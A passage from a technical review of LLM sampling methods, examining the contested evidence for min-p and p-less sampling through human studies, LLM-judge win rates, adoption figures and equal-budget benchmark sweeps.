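With p_base = 0.1, min-p keeps a token if its score is within 2.3 of the top score at temperature 1, or within 6.9 at temperature 3. The pool still grows with temperature, so at a high enough temperature min-p will include nonsense too.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrated the rule with two prompts, a story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued" and the rainbow definition mentioned earlier. The table gives some of their percentages, with both samplers at temperature 3.

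| Prompt | Token | T = 1 | T = 3 | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | was | 70.3 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 18.5 |
| Battle | lasted | 9.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Battle | seemed | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Rainbow | light | 98.3 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Rainbow | sunlight | 1.3 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 19.1 |
| Rainbow | water | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | – |

Min-p was the stricter sampler for both prompts, although Nguyen and colleagues present the battle as a case in which it increases diversity. For the rainbow, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also keeps "water" and "moisture". For the battle, rescaling raised "was" from 11.9% to 18.5% under min-p, so the surviving tokens held about 64% of the original probability, compared with about 91% under top-p. A truncation sampler only removes the least likely tokens, so it cannot make a single draw more varied than plain temperature sampling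 at the same temperature. Min-p can therefore increase diversity only by making a higher temperature usable.

The two samplers' settings are also hard to match. In another of the paper's examples, the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three of them and min-p at 0.1 keeps one. Comparing the samplers at one setting each may therefore show which setting is stricter rather than which sampler is better.

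### The human study

For the human study, Meta's Llama 3 70B generated responses to the prompt "Write me a creative story?" at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Each temperature had two "diversity settings", a low one with top-p at 0.1 and min-p at 0.2, and a high one with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 70 people through the survey platform Prolific and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. These raters read three short samples from each sampler under each condition and scored each set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The raters were blinded, with the samplers labelled only as Models A, B and C. But the labels stayed the same throughout, so a rater who liked Model A early on could have favoured it later.

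In the version that ICLR's reviewers read, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and that the difference was statistically significant. They described a study of two samplers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that a third of all the scores in the posted data were for one the paper didn't mention, plain temperature sampling.

This was a serious omission, because plain temperature sampling is the control for truncation. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that they had collected the scores and added them to the paper's table. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dates the change to 15 March 2025, after review had ended. At the low-diversity setting, min-p scored below plain temperature sampling for both quality and diversity at temperatures 1 and 2, and above it only at temperature 3.

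The claim of significance came from one paired t-test, which tests whether the average difference between paired scores is larger than chance would explain. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on pooled scores from both measures, all three temperatures and both diversity settings. At the low-diversity setting of 0.1, top-p keeps only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, which makes it nearly greedy. Raters gave its sets of stories about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Based on the published averages, min-p led top-p by 3.2 points at the low-diversity setting and by 0.4 at the high one, so about 90% of the pooled lead came from a setting that few people would choose for stories. The developers later called the low settings "quite experimental".

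### Twelve tests in place of one

Schaeffer and colleagues focused on the high-diversity setting, where min-p was supposed to do best, and tested each comparison separately. They used one-sided tests, which check only for evidence in min-p's favour. The table gives the average scores and the resulting p-values.

| Measure | T | Plain | Top-p | Min-p | p-value, min-p over plain | p-value, min-p over top-p |
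|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 | 0.370 | 0.023 |
| Quality | 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 0.260 | 0.121 |
| Quality | 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Diversity | 1 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 | 0.378 | 0.006 |
| Diversity | 2 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| Diversity | 3 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 | 0.201 | 0.195 |

Min-p has the highest average in every row and also beat top-p on every low-diversity average, so the original sentence about top-p was true of the averages. But most of the leads are small, and only five of the 12 p-values are below 0.05.

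Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If min-p had no advantage anywhere and the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, even when tests are related, as these are because each min-p score appears in two of them. After the correction, the only significant result is that raters scored min-p's stories higher for quality than plain temperature sampling's at temperature 3.

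The correction suits the question of whether min-p is better in any comparison. Five of the 12 tests passed, well above the 0.6 expected by chance, so the data hint at an advantage somewhere. But the claim that min-p is "consistently better" fails if even one comparison goes the other way. To support it, every test has to pass, so even the largest p-value must be significant (an intersection-union test). This needs no correction, because chance will rarely produce 12 passes. The largest p-value here is 0.378, which is far from significant.

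This standard is very demanding. If min-p really were better in all 12 comparisons, and each test independently had an 80% chance of detecting it, all 12 would pass only 7% of the time. Failing to meet the standard is therefore poor evidence that the samplers are equal. Schaeffer and colleagues overstate their result when they write that min-p "does not improve quality or diversity". The tests support only their more careful conclusion, that the evidence fails to support the claim.

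Neither analysis could account for chance differences between the stories. All the raters read the same three samples for each condition, so their scores are much better evidence about those samples than about the sampler. Plain temperature sampling gives some idea of how large this effect could be. It has no truncation setting, so its "low" and "high" sets came from identical settings at each temperature, yet at temperature 1 they scored 7.08 and 7.66 for diversity. That gap of 0.58 is larger than 10 of min-p's 12 leads in the table. The other stories raters were reading at the time may explain some of the gap, but a t-test on the raters' scores can't remove either effect. Generating many more stories per condition and giving different ones to different raters would have helped more than recruiting extra raters.

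### The raters' comments and a second study

Nguyen and colleagues also asked raters which model they liked best and why. They originally reported that participants "frequently noted" that min-p's outputs were more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the written answers by preference and found that more raters had chosen plain temperature sampling than min-p, and that min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p. They quote 11 comments in their appendix, all in favour of plain temperature sampling. These comments are also a selection, but Schaeffer and colleagues posted their sorting of the answers so others could check it. In the latest version of their own paper, from November 2025, Nguyen and colleagues say only that the feedback "provided varied perspectives".

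They also suggest that the raters missed obvious nonsense. Raters gave 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage from plain temperature sampling at temperature 3 that contains the words "water cascader down massive cavern". If the raters were that lenient, their scores are weak evidence about any of the samplers, including min-p.

After the criticisms, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study. They asked new raters to read closely and penalise incoherence, and replaced the three short samples with one complete story per condition. They also changed software because they had found that the first program applied temperature after truncation, which weakens truncation's effect at high temperatures. The table shows the average quality scores. Plain temperature sampling has two scores at each temperature because it appeared in both diversity settings.

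| Temperature | Plain | Top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.1 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43, 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.20 | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03, 1.30 | 7.37 | 1.37 | 7.50 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03, 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.03 | 5.80 | 1.27 |

At temperature 3, only min-p at 0.1 produced a readable story, as one would expect from its rule. The difference is too large to attribute to noise in the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues say the result confirms min-p's main advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a user can get a better story from any of the samplers at a lower temperature. The best scores were 7.43 for plain temperature sampling, 7.37 for top-p and 7.57 for min-p, and the gaps between them are smaller than the standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. Both sides accept that min-p's quality is lower at temperature 3 than at temperature 1, but they disagree about whether that makes the advantage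 irrelevant.

The second study was badly suited to testing whether stories generated at higher temperatures were more varied. Raters gave a "diversity" score, but they had only one story per condition, so they could not judge how much a sampler's stories differ from one another. The paper reports a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2, the highest in the study, which would support the claim that min-p gains variety but loses some quality. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the posted data, which would put it below all three samplers' scores at temperature 1. The November 2025 version of the paper still gives 7.80.

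The two studies also differ on plain temperature sampling, whose quality rating at temperature 3 fell from about 6.8 in the first study to about 1 in the second. The order of temperature and truncation can't be the reason, because plain sampling has no truncation. The stricter instructions and longer stories may explain the drop. Or the program used in the first study may have truncated by default, in which case its "plain" stories didn't come from plain temperature sampling. Generating stories with both programs at the same settings would help settle this.

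### Scores from an LLM judge

Nguyen and colleagues also used an LLM judge, a language model that compares outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read pairs of creative texts by a smaller model, OpenChat 3.5. One text in each pair came from the setting under test and the other from plain temperature sampling at temperature 1. The paper originally named neither the judge nor the model that wrote the texts, and gave no confidence intervals. The latest version includes both names and a table of nearly 40 runs. These are the win rates for min-p and top-p at temperature 1:

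| Sampler | Setting | Win rate | In the original results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p | 0.02 | 50.43% | No |
| Min-p | 0.05 | 52.01% | Yes |
| Min-p | 0.1 | 50.14% | No |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 50.07% | Yes |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 50.22% | No |
| Top-p | 0.98 | 50.43% | No |

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the paper had reported 52.01% rather than 50.14% for min-p, but 50.07% rather than 50.43% for top-p. In the full table, the reported scores are the highest of three for min-p and the lowest of three for top-p. The choice of top-p score may be innocent, because it came from a setting of 0.9, which was the paper's main top-p setting elsewhere. For min-p, the developers used both 0.05 and 0.1 elsewhere and reported the higher score here. They have since replaced the top-p score of 50.07% with 50.43%.

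The replacement reduces min-p's lead from 1.94 to 1.58 percentage points, which makes little practical difference. Each win rate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.7 points, so all six are compatible with an even split. Choosing the higher score was bad practice, but these scores would have been too imprecise to rank the samplers even if the choice had been fair.

Min-p's best result, the highest of 13 combinations of temperature and p_base, was a 56.5% win rate with p_base = 0.1 at temperature 1.5. The interval excludes 50%, but if all 13 combinations had a true win rate of 50%, the best would still be expected to score about 53%. The developers also ran the winning combination with a second seed, and it scored 52.9%, with an interval that includes 50%. A modest advantage is still plausible. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p had about twice as many settings as top-p and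 ten times as many as plain temperature sampling, so it had more chances to score well by luck.

The design also never compared min-p texts directly with top-p texts, and LLM judges are not always consistent across pairs. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. One of the baseline scores also looks wrong. In the main table, plain temperature sampling has a win rate of 53.2% at temperature 1.5, while in the full table, top-p has 2.1% or less at the same temperature for settings from 0.9 to 0.98. Top-p removes unlikely tokens that plain temperature sampling keeps, so it is hard to see how it could do so much worse.

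Nguyen and colleagues later ran a better-designed test, in which an OpenAI model directly compared pairs of min-p and top-p stories, shown in random order. Min-p averaged 3.55 out of 10 for creativity and 2.96 for narrative flow, compared with 3.09 and 2.26 for top-p. These averages cover only three prompts and include temperatures as high as 5, where both samplers produced very poor text. At temperature 1, min-p scored higher on most measures, though the paper gives no uncertainty estimates for these scores.

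### Adoption as evidence

The reviewed paper also stated that more than 54,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used min-p, and that these repositories had a combined 1.1 million stars. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 453,000 stars in total across eight leading language-model projects in March 2025. The developers explained that the figures came from searching GitHub for "min-p", which returned many false positives. They retracted the unsubstantiated figures from the final conference version.

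By then the figures had helped the paper. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, had praised min-p's adoption. One reviewer considered adoption more important than the benchmark results. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) calls the figures "fabricated" but also traces them to the faulty search, which sounds more like carelessness than invention.

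Nguyen and colleagues replaced the old figures with a list of projects that offer min-p as an option. By their count, these projects had about 668,000 stars in total in May 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to publishing a book and then claiming credit for the library. People star these projects for many reasons, and most of the stars would be there without min-p. A narrower search found more than 13,000 code files that mention min-p alongside other sampling settings. This is better evidence that people use min-p, though a file may list the option without switching it on.

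Adoption has some value as evidence, because hobbyists who try several samplers and keep one have made an informal comparison, and their choice may reflect qualities that a benchmark misses. But to interpret it, a researcher would need to know how many people tried both min-p and top-p, how many kept min-p, and whether they had tuned top-p as carefully. Star counts don't provide this information. Users may also have adopted min-p because of the claims that reviewers were supposed to check, in which case its popularity can't confirm them.

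The corrections to the paper received no further review. According to Schaeffer, the developers acknowledged some of the changes in a comment on OpenReview, which hosts ICLR's reviews. Schaeffer considers the comment incomplete and misleading. In the November 2025 version, the results section claims "advantages over top-p sampling, especially at higher temperatures", which is more modest than "consistently", but the conclusion still states that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity". Schaeffer and colleagues also tested min-p on mathematics problems with equal tuning budgets, as the next section describes.

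### A later paper that relied on min-p

Other researchers soon repeated the claim that min-p increases diversity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, reports that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, whether the answers come from one model or several. As Schaeffer recounts, Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment with min-p, which they described as a way of "enhancing generation diversity", to test whether decoding could fix this. Of the pairs of responses, 81% still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that preserving diversity would require changing how models are trained.

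Schaeffer objects that this inference assumes min-p increases diversity, which the evidence had never established. If min-p doesn't, its failure is not evidence about methods that do. The objection is sound, and it is stronger because min-p works by truncation, so at a given temperature it can only narrow the choice of each token. A test of what decoding can do for diversity should therefore also include plain temperature sampling at several temperatures, with a check on quality.

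Schaeffer goes further and writes that min-p "didn't enhance diversity" in this experiment. That doesn't follow from the two percentages, because both are for min-p and Schaeffer doesn't give the same percentages for an ordinary sampler. The objection also doesn't affect the paper's main finding about how similar the answers are, since that doesn't depend on min-p. It leaves open whether another decoding method, or a higher temperature, could make the answers more varied without making them worse.

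## Min-p and p-less sampling under equal tuning

Schaeffer began examining min-p after a Stanford doctoral student asked for help. The student had found min-p exciting and spent three months trying to improve on it. According to the blog post by Schaeffer and colleagues, the student came to believe that all sampling methods were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them win. Schaeffer later traced this to tuning, because a researcher who doesn't control how many settings each sampler gets can make almost any sampler look like the best.

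### How unequal tuning produces a lead

Suppose that two samplers are identical and that chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher tries 20 settings of the first sampler and 2 of the second, then reports the best score for each. On average, the best of 20 is 1.87 points above the true mean and the best of 2 is 0.56 points above it, so the first sampler seems about 1.3 points better. It gets the higher score 91% of the time (20/22). In their tests with an LLM judge, min-p's developers tried roughly ten times as many settings for min-p as for plain temperature sampling.

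A standard deviation of 1 point is realistic. GSM8K, a widely used test of grade-school mathematics, has 1,319 test problems, so random draws alone can give a single run's score a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points. Settings also differ in real quality, so a larger tuning budget leads to better settings as well as luckier scores.

Giving both samplers in the example an equal budget of 20 settings would remove the bias, but one would still typically lead by about 0.6 points because of noise. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over more seeds, or by running only the winning settings on new questions.

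### The GSM8K sweep

Min-p's developers tested it on GSM8K and on GPQA's science questions, and claimed "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". Schaeffer and colleagues tested this claim on GSM8K with nine models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They tested each model before and after its training to follow instructions.

They ran each version at 31 temperatures, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. Top-k, top-p and min-p each had six settings at every temperature, or 186 combinations per sampler. Plain temperature sampling has only temperature to adjust, so it had 31. With three seeds for each combination, the full design comes to nearly 32,000 runs. This sweep and a later repeat took about 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips.

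To compare the samplers at equal tuning budgets, they used a "best-of-N" analysis:

1. Average each combination's accuracy over the three seeds.
2. Pick N of a sampler's combinations at random and note the best accuracy among them.
3. Repeat this 150 times and average the results.
4. Do the same for every N from 1 to 100 and for every sampler, and plot the averages against N.

The curve estimates the accuracy someone can expect after trying N settings. At N = 1, it is the average over all of a sampler's combinations. Since 20 of the 31 temperatures were above 1, the left end of the curve favours samplers that still work at high temperatures. The right end approaches the sampler's best score across all temperatures.

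The curves were very similar. According to the blog post by Schaeffer and colleagues, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

A second analysis subtracted the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best score, again with N settings for each sampler. Schaeffer and colleagues report that min-p matched or underperformed the others. But this comparison slightly disadvantages min-p, because it takes min-p's best score from N settings and the others' best score from 3N. If all four samplers were identical and scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, then at N = 20 min-p's best score would average 1.87 points above the mean and the best of the other 60 would average 2.32, so min-p would seem to trail by 0.45 points. The first analysis doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

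Min-p's developers then pointed out a mistake in the prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues had used a format meant only for Llama models because they copied a command from the developers' public notebook. Schaeffer's team repeated the sweep with GSM8K's standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher on two models. According to the blog post, these were the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

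The paper describes the exceptions as 2 of 12 models, although nine models in two versions make 18. Neither the paper nor the blog post explains the 12, and repeating the sweep only for the models that had received the wrong format would have given 14. The number may be a mistake, or the second sweep may have been smaller than the first. The two exceptions could be luck, since four equally good samplers would each come first on several models. They could also reflect something about Gemma 2, since both models belong to that family. Running more seeds on new problems would help distinguish these explanations.

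The sweep is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best score these models can reach on GSM8K. But it tested only small models on one benchmark, which has some ambiguous or mislabelled problems and may have been in the models' training data. Many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where the samplers hardly differ, and at temperature 0 all four samplers are the same greedy method. A mathematics test with one right answer to each problem is therefore unlikely to reveal much difference between samplers, and it doesn't measure variety. Schaeffer and colleagues say that more research is needed before concluding that all samplers perform alike, and that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures.

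### P-less sampling

A year after min-p's success, ICLR selected another truncation sampler for an oral presentation. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, proposed a rule with no setting to tune. P-less sampling first applies temperature, then adds up the squares of all the tokens' probabilities:

L = Σ pᵢ²

P-less sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least L = Σ pᵢ². L is the chance that two independent draws pick the same token, which was 0.33 for the five words that could follow "The cat slept on the". Tan and colleagues interpret L as the chance that a random guess is right, if the model's probabilities are accurate. At least one token always survives, because L can't exceed the top token's probability (Σ pᵢ² ≤ p_max × Σ pᵢ = p_max). If ten tokens each have a probability of 10%, L is also 10% and all ten survive.

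For the five words, p-less is much stricter than min-p at its common setting of 0.1:

| Temperature | P-less threshold | Words kept by p-less | Words kept by min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 44.7% | sofa | sofa, floor, bed |
| 1.0 | 33.2% | sofa | all five |
| 1.5 | 26.0% | sofa | all five |
| 2.0 | 23.3% | sofa, floor | all five |

Real models behave similarly. When Llama 3 70B answered GPQA questions at temperature 1, p-less kept an average of 1.01 tokens per step and min-p 1.32. At temperature 2, p-less kept 1.17 and min-p 1.82, while top-p at 0.9 kept about 74,000. On such questions p-less is nearly greedy decoding, which explains much of its resistance to high temperatures. But p-less isn't always greedy, and Tan and colleagues report that it does significantly better than greedy decoding on creative writing.

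Tan and colleagues argue for p-less because the best setting for any other sampler depends on the task and the temperature, so users have to search again whenever either changes. P-less removes that search, apart from the choice of temperature, although the exponent in its rule is also a choice. They define a family of thresholds with an adjustable "order", where p-less has order 2, low orders keep almost every token and very high orders give greedy decoding. They tested several orders on GSM8K with a reasoning model from DeepSeek. At temperature 1 the scores were within about two points of one another, but at temperature 2 order 1 scored 9.0%, order 1.6 scored 86.2% and p-less scored 89.2%. Order 2 seems to be a good value to fix.

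### What the p-less results show

Tan and colleagues claim that p-less "consistently outperforms existing sampling approaches". Their main measure is accuracy averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 (the area under the accuracy curve, scaled from 0 to 1). They tested three models on GSM8K, GPQA and two sets of general-knowledge questions, CSQA and QASC. The baselines were top-p, min-p and three less common samplers, each at one commonly used setting. P-less beat the best baseline in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and trailed it by 0.005 or less in the other three.

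Schaeffer objects that the p-less paper repeats the min-p paper's errors, starting with its use of untuned baselines. Tan and colleagues did try about 20 baseline settings, but published those results only for Llama 2 7B. The table shows how this tuning changed the best baseline's average accuracy.

| Test | Best baseline at customary settings | Best baseline after the sweep | P-less |
|---|---|---|---|
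| CSQA | 0.488 | 0.501 | 0.503 |
| GPQA | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| GSM8K | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.267 |
| QASC | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.537 |

Schaeffer is right that the gaps shrink. P-less loses most of its lead on CSQA and GSM8K, and about half of its lead on QASC. But the comparison now favours the baselines, because the best of 20 settings is more likely to score well by chance than a single rule is. P-less still matches or beats them, which supports the argument for a sampler that needs no tuning.

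Schaeffer also objects that the average includes temperatures at which the other samplers fail. Two thirds of the temperature range from 0.5 to 2.0 lies above 1. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, p-less averaged 0.562 and top-p 0.438, and about 96% of that gap came from temperatures above 1. At temperature 2, p-less solved 53.7% of the problems and top-p solved 0.2%.

One way to remove this effect is to compare each sampler at its best temperature. The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with three of the samplers, each at the best of the same five temperatures.

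| Model | Test | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | P-less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CSQA | 49.9 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | GPQA | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 26.0 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | QASC | 53.7 | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B | CSQA | 70.8 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPQA | 23.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 57.0 | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B | QASC | 74.9 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
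| Llama 3 70B | CSQA | 82.5 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | GPQA | 39.5 | 39.3 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | QASC | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.5 |

P-less beats min-p in nine of the 12 rows, but its median lead is only half a point. The one large gap, on GPQA with Mistral, is probably noise. Tan and colleagues also tested a variant of p-less that lowers the threshold by at most one divided by the vocabulary size, or 0.003 percentage points for 32,000 tokens. The two versions therefore nearly always keep the same tokens, yet at the temperature where p-less scored 28.6%, the variant scored 22.3%. Since two nearly identical samplers can differ by six points on this test, a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one sampler is better. As Schaeffer notes, Tan and colleagues give no significance tests for accuracy.

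Schaeffer also describes the results at temperature 1 as mixed, which is accurate because p-less had the highest score in 7 of the 12 cases and a baseline beat it in the other five. But six equally good samplers would each come first in only two cases on average, so p-less may have a small real advantage on these tests. A stricter setting or a lower temperature might give the baselines the same advantage.

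The human study has a more serious problem. Six people, three of them the paper's authors, compared stories by Llama 2 7B for 100 prompts. The p-less stories were generated at temperature 2, and the others with plain temperature sampling at temperature 1. Schaeffer correctly points out that this changes the temperature and the sampler together. An LLM judge had already compared the same model's stories with the same baseline, and p-less had a win rate of 65.6% at temperature 2 but only 55.1% at temperature 1. So people saw p-less at the temperature with its highest win rate of the three tested. Top-p had a win rate of 62.1% at temperature 1, so it would have been a stronger baseline than plain sampling.

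P-less won 58.8% of the majority votes. The published percentages are consistent with 93 pairs of stories, of which 25 were ties and p-less won 40 of the other 68. The 95% interval for 40 wins out of 68 is 47% to 70%, which includes an even split. The authors' own votes were not much more favourable to p-less than the other raters' votes.

Schaeffer has begun adding p-less to the GSM8K sweep and says in the blog post that the differences "largely vanish" at equal budgets, but gives no figures. Schaeffer also dismisses min-p as a weak baseline. That is reasonable for someone who tunes every sampler, but min-p had the best average across temperatures of the five baselines in 10 of the 12 cases.

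### Comparison at equal diversity

Tests of creative writing need to compare samplers at equal diversity as well as equal tuning budgets, because the comparison is still unfair if one sampler's settings are all more conservative than the other's.

In the five-word example, identical temperatures don't achieve this. At temperature 1, top-k with k = 3 has an entropy of 1.37 bits, while plain temperature sampling has 1.90 bits. Plain sampling reaches 1.37 bits when its temperature is lowered to 0.6. It then picks "sofa" 68% of the time and "piano" 2% of the time, whereas top-k picks "sofa" 58% of the time and never picks "piano". Comparing these two settings would show whether truncation is a better way to reduce variety by the same amount.

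Nadeem and colleagues found that top-k, top-p and temperature sampling produced text of similar quality at equal diversity. They used a model fine-tuned on news articles and generated 50,000 texts per setting to measure diversity. To measure quality, they asked crowdworkers how likely each of 200 texts was to appear in a news article. Combining samplers didn't help. For example, top-k with k = 500 and a temperature of 0.8 gave almost the same quality and diversity as top-k with k = 30 alone.

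Zhang and colleagues, who found top-p best at low diversity, tried five settings per sampler. To check their raters, they sent out the same 150 tasks at midnight and at noon, and the two groups of raters reached consistent conclusions. The ratings therefore seem reliable, and the disagreement with Nadeem and colleagues may come from the models, the texts or the questions the raters were asked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison must cover a range of diversity levels, since a test at only one level could have missed top-p's advantage.

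Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, give a theoretical reason to expect small differences between sampling methods. They look for the decoding method most likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts, given a minimum diversity and a limit on implausible text. They prove that this method is a form of temperature sampling with extra weight on tokens likely to lead to a correct answer. If the model's probabilities already track correctness, the extra weight is redundant and, under a further condition, ordinary temperature sampling is close to optimal. Otherwise, a more sophisticated method can do better than ordinary temperature sampling. Their own method, which looks a few tokens ahead, came first in 16 of 18 coding tests.

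The p-less results for Mistral's stories allow a rough comparison at equal diversity. Tan and colleagues measured diversity by counting repeated word sequences, and min-p scored 70.4 at temperature 1. P-less scored 68.6 at temperature 1.5 and 74.9 at temperature 2, so it would match min-p's diversity at about 1.6. The LLM judge gave min-p a win rate of 66.5% at temperature 1. It gave p-less 67.0% at 1.5 and 60.3% at 2, which suggests about 65% at 1.6. With 100 prompts, a gap of about 1.5 points is not evidence of a difference. The diversity measure is also imperfect, because a story can avoid repetition and still resemble the model's other stories.

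### Best settings and default settings

Someone who runs a model on one task many times can test settings, and should care about the best score each sampler reaches after equal tuning. In the GSM8K sweep, the choice of sampler hardly affected that score for these models. A hobbyist who never changes a program's sampler settings should care about the default, and so should a company whose software has to handle many tasks it can't predict. For these users, a sampler that works over a wide range of temperatures is useful even if it never beats a well-tuned rival. Despite the criticisms, Schaeffer calls this a "genuinely useful concept".

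Averaged over temperatures, Llama 2 7B scored 0.210 on GSM8K with top-p at its default of 0.9, 0.264 with top-p at 0.4, and 0.267 with p-less. For someone who changes the temperature freely, p-less is therefore much better than default top-p but barely better than top-p tuned for the same temperature range.

A comparison of defaults can also mislead, if the researcher combines settings that people rarely use together. A top-p of 0.9 is common at ordinary temperatures, but few people would use it at a temperature of 2. For Mistral on GSM8K, p-less led top-p by 53.5 points at temperature 2 and by 0.6 at temperature 1. Only the lead at temperature 1 shows what a typical top-p user would gain by switching.

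## Thirteen models at ordinary and high temperatures

The scores that min-p's developers published also depend heavily on temperature. Nguyen and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on GSM8K at five temperatures and reported the percentage of problems it solved.

| Temperature | Plain | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.56 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
| 1.0 | 17.51 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
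| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At temperature 0.7, top-p leads min-p by less than the standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. Min-p's largest lead is nearly 18 points, at temperature 1.5, but it solves only about half as many problems there as at 0.7, so anyone who wanted correct answers would lower the temperature instead. On GPQA at temperature 3, min-p scored 24.55% and top-p scored 0.46%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Min-p's answers were readable but no more accurate than guesses.

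### Samplers that ignore temperature

Two newer truncation samplers keep the same tokens at every temperature. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, proposed keeping every token whose score satisfies

zᵢ ≥ z_max − nσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole vocabulary and n is usually 1. Temperature divides every score by T, so it shrinks σ and the gaps between scores by the same factor, and the same tokens pass. For the five words that could follow "The cat slept on the", σ is 0.77 and the threshold is 1.35, so top-nσ keeps "sofa" and "floor" whether the temperature is 0.7 or 3.

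Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, sort the scores and look for a sharp drop. They divide the gap after each token by the token's rank and cut at the largest result, which favours drops near the top of the list. In the example, the gap of 0.73 after "sofa" wins, so Min-k keeps only that word. (A fallback rule can keep more tokens when the scores are nearly flat.)

Ding and colleagues tested both samplers against older ones. These are some of their GSM8K scores, in percent:

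| Model | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p | Top-nσ | Min-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 54.1 | 46.6 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 79.1 | 56.3 | 85.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 |

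At temperature 1 the samplers score within about two points of each other on both models. At temperature 2 they differ by 30 points on Llama and by less than one on Qwen, so a researcher who tested only one of these models would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. Four people compared 200 pairs of texts from the two new samplers, Min-k and top-nσ. They preferred Min-k 75 times and top-nσ 67 times, with 58 ties, and the difference is not significant.

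Scores from separate papers can't show which sampler is better. Tang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with top-p at 0.9. At temperature 1 they got 78.5%, close to the 76.3% in the table, but at temperature 2 they got 0.0%, while Ding and colleagues got 46.6%. Differences in software, prompts or the order of operations could explain the gap.

### One test setup for every model

La Rosa held these things fixed in a comparison of thirteen models published in September 2026. The models have 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. They answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. All thirteen ran with greedy decoding and plain temperature sampling. Ten also ran with top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05, top-nσ at 1, and versions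 of top-p and min-p that truncate before applying temperature. These eight decoding configurations produced 232,700 outputs, including repetitions and checks.

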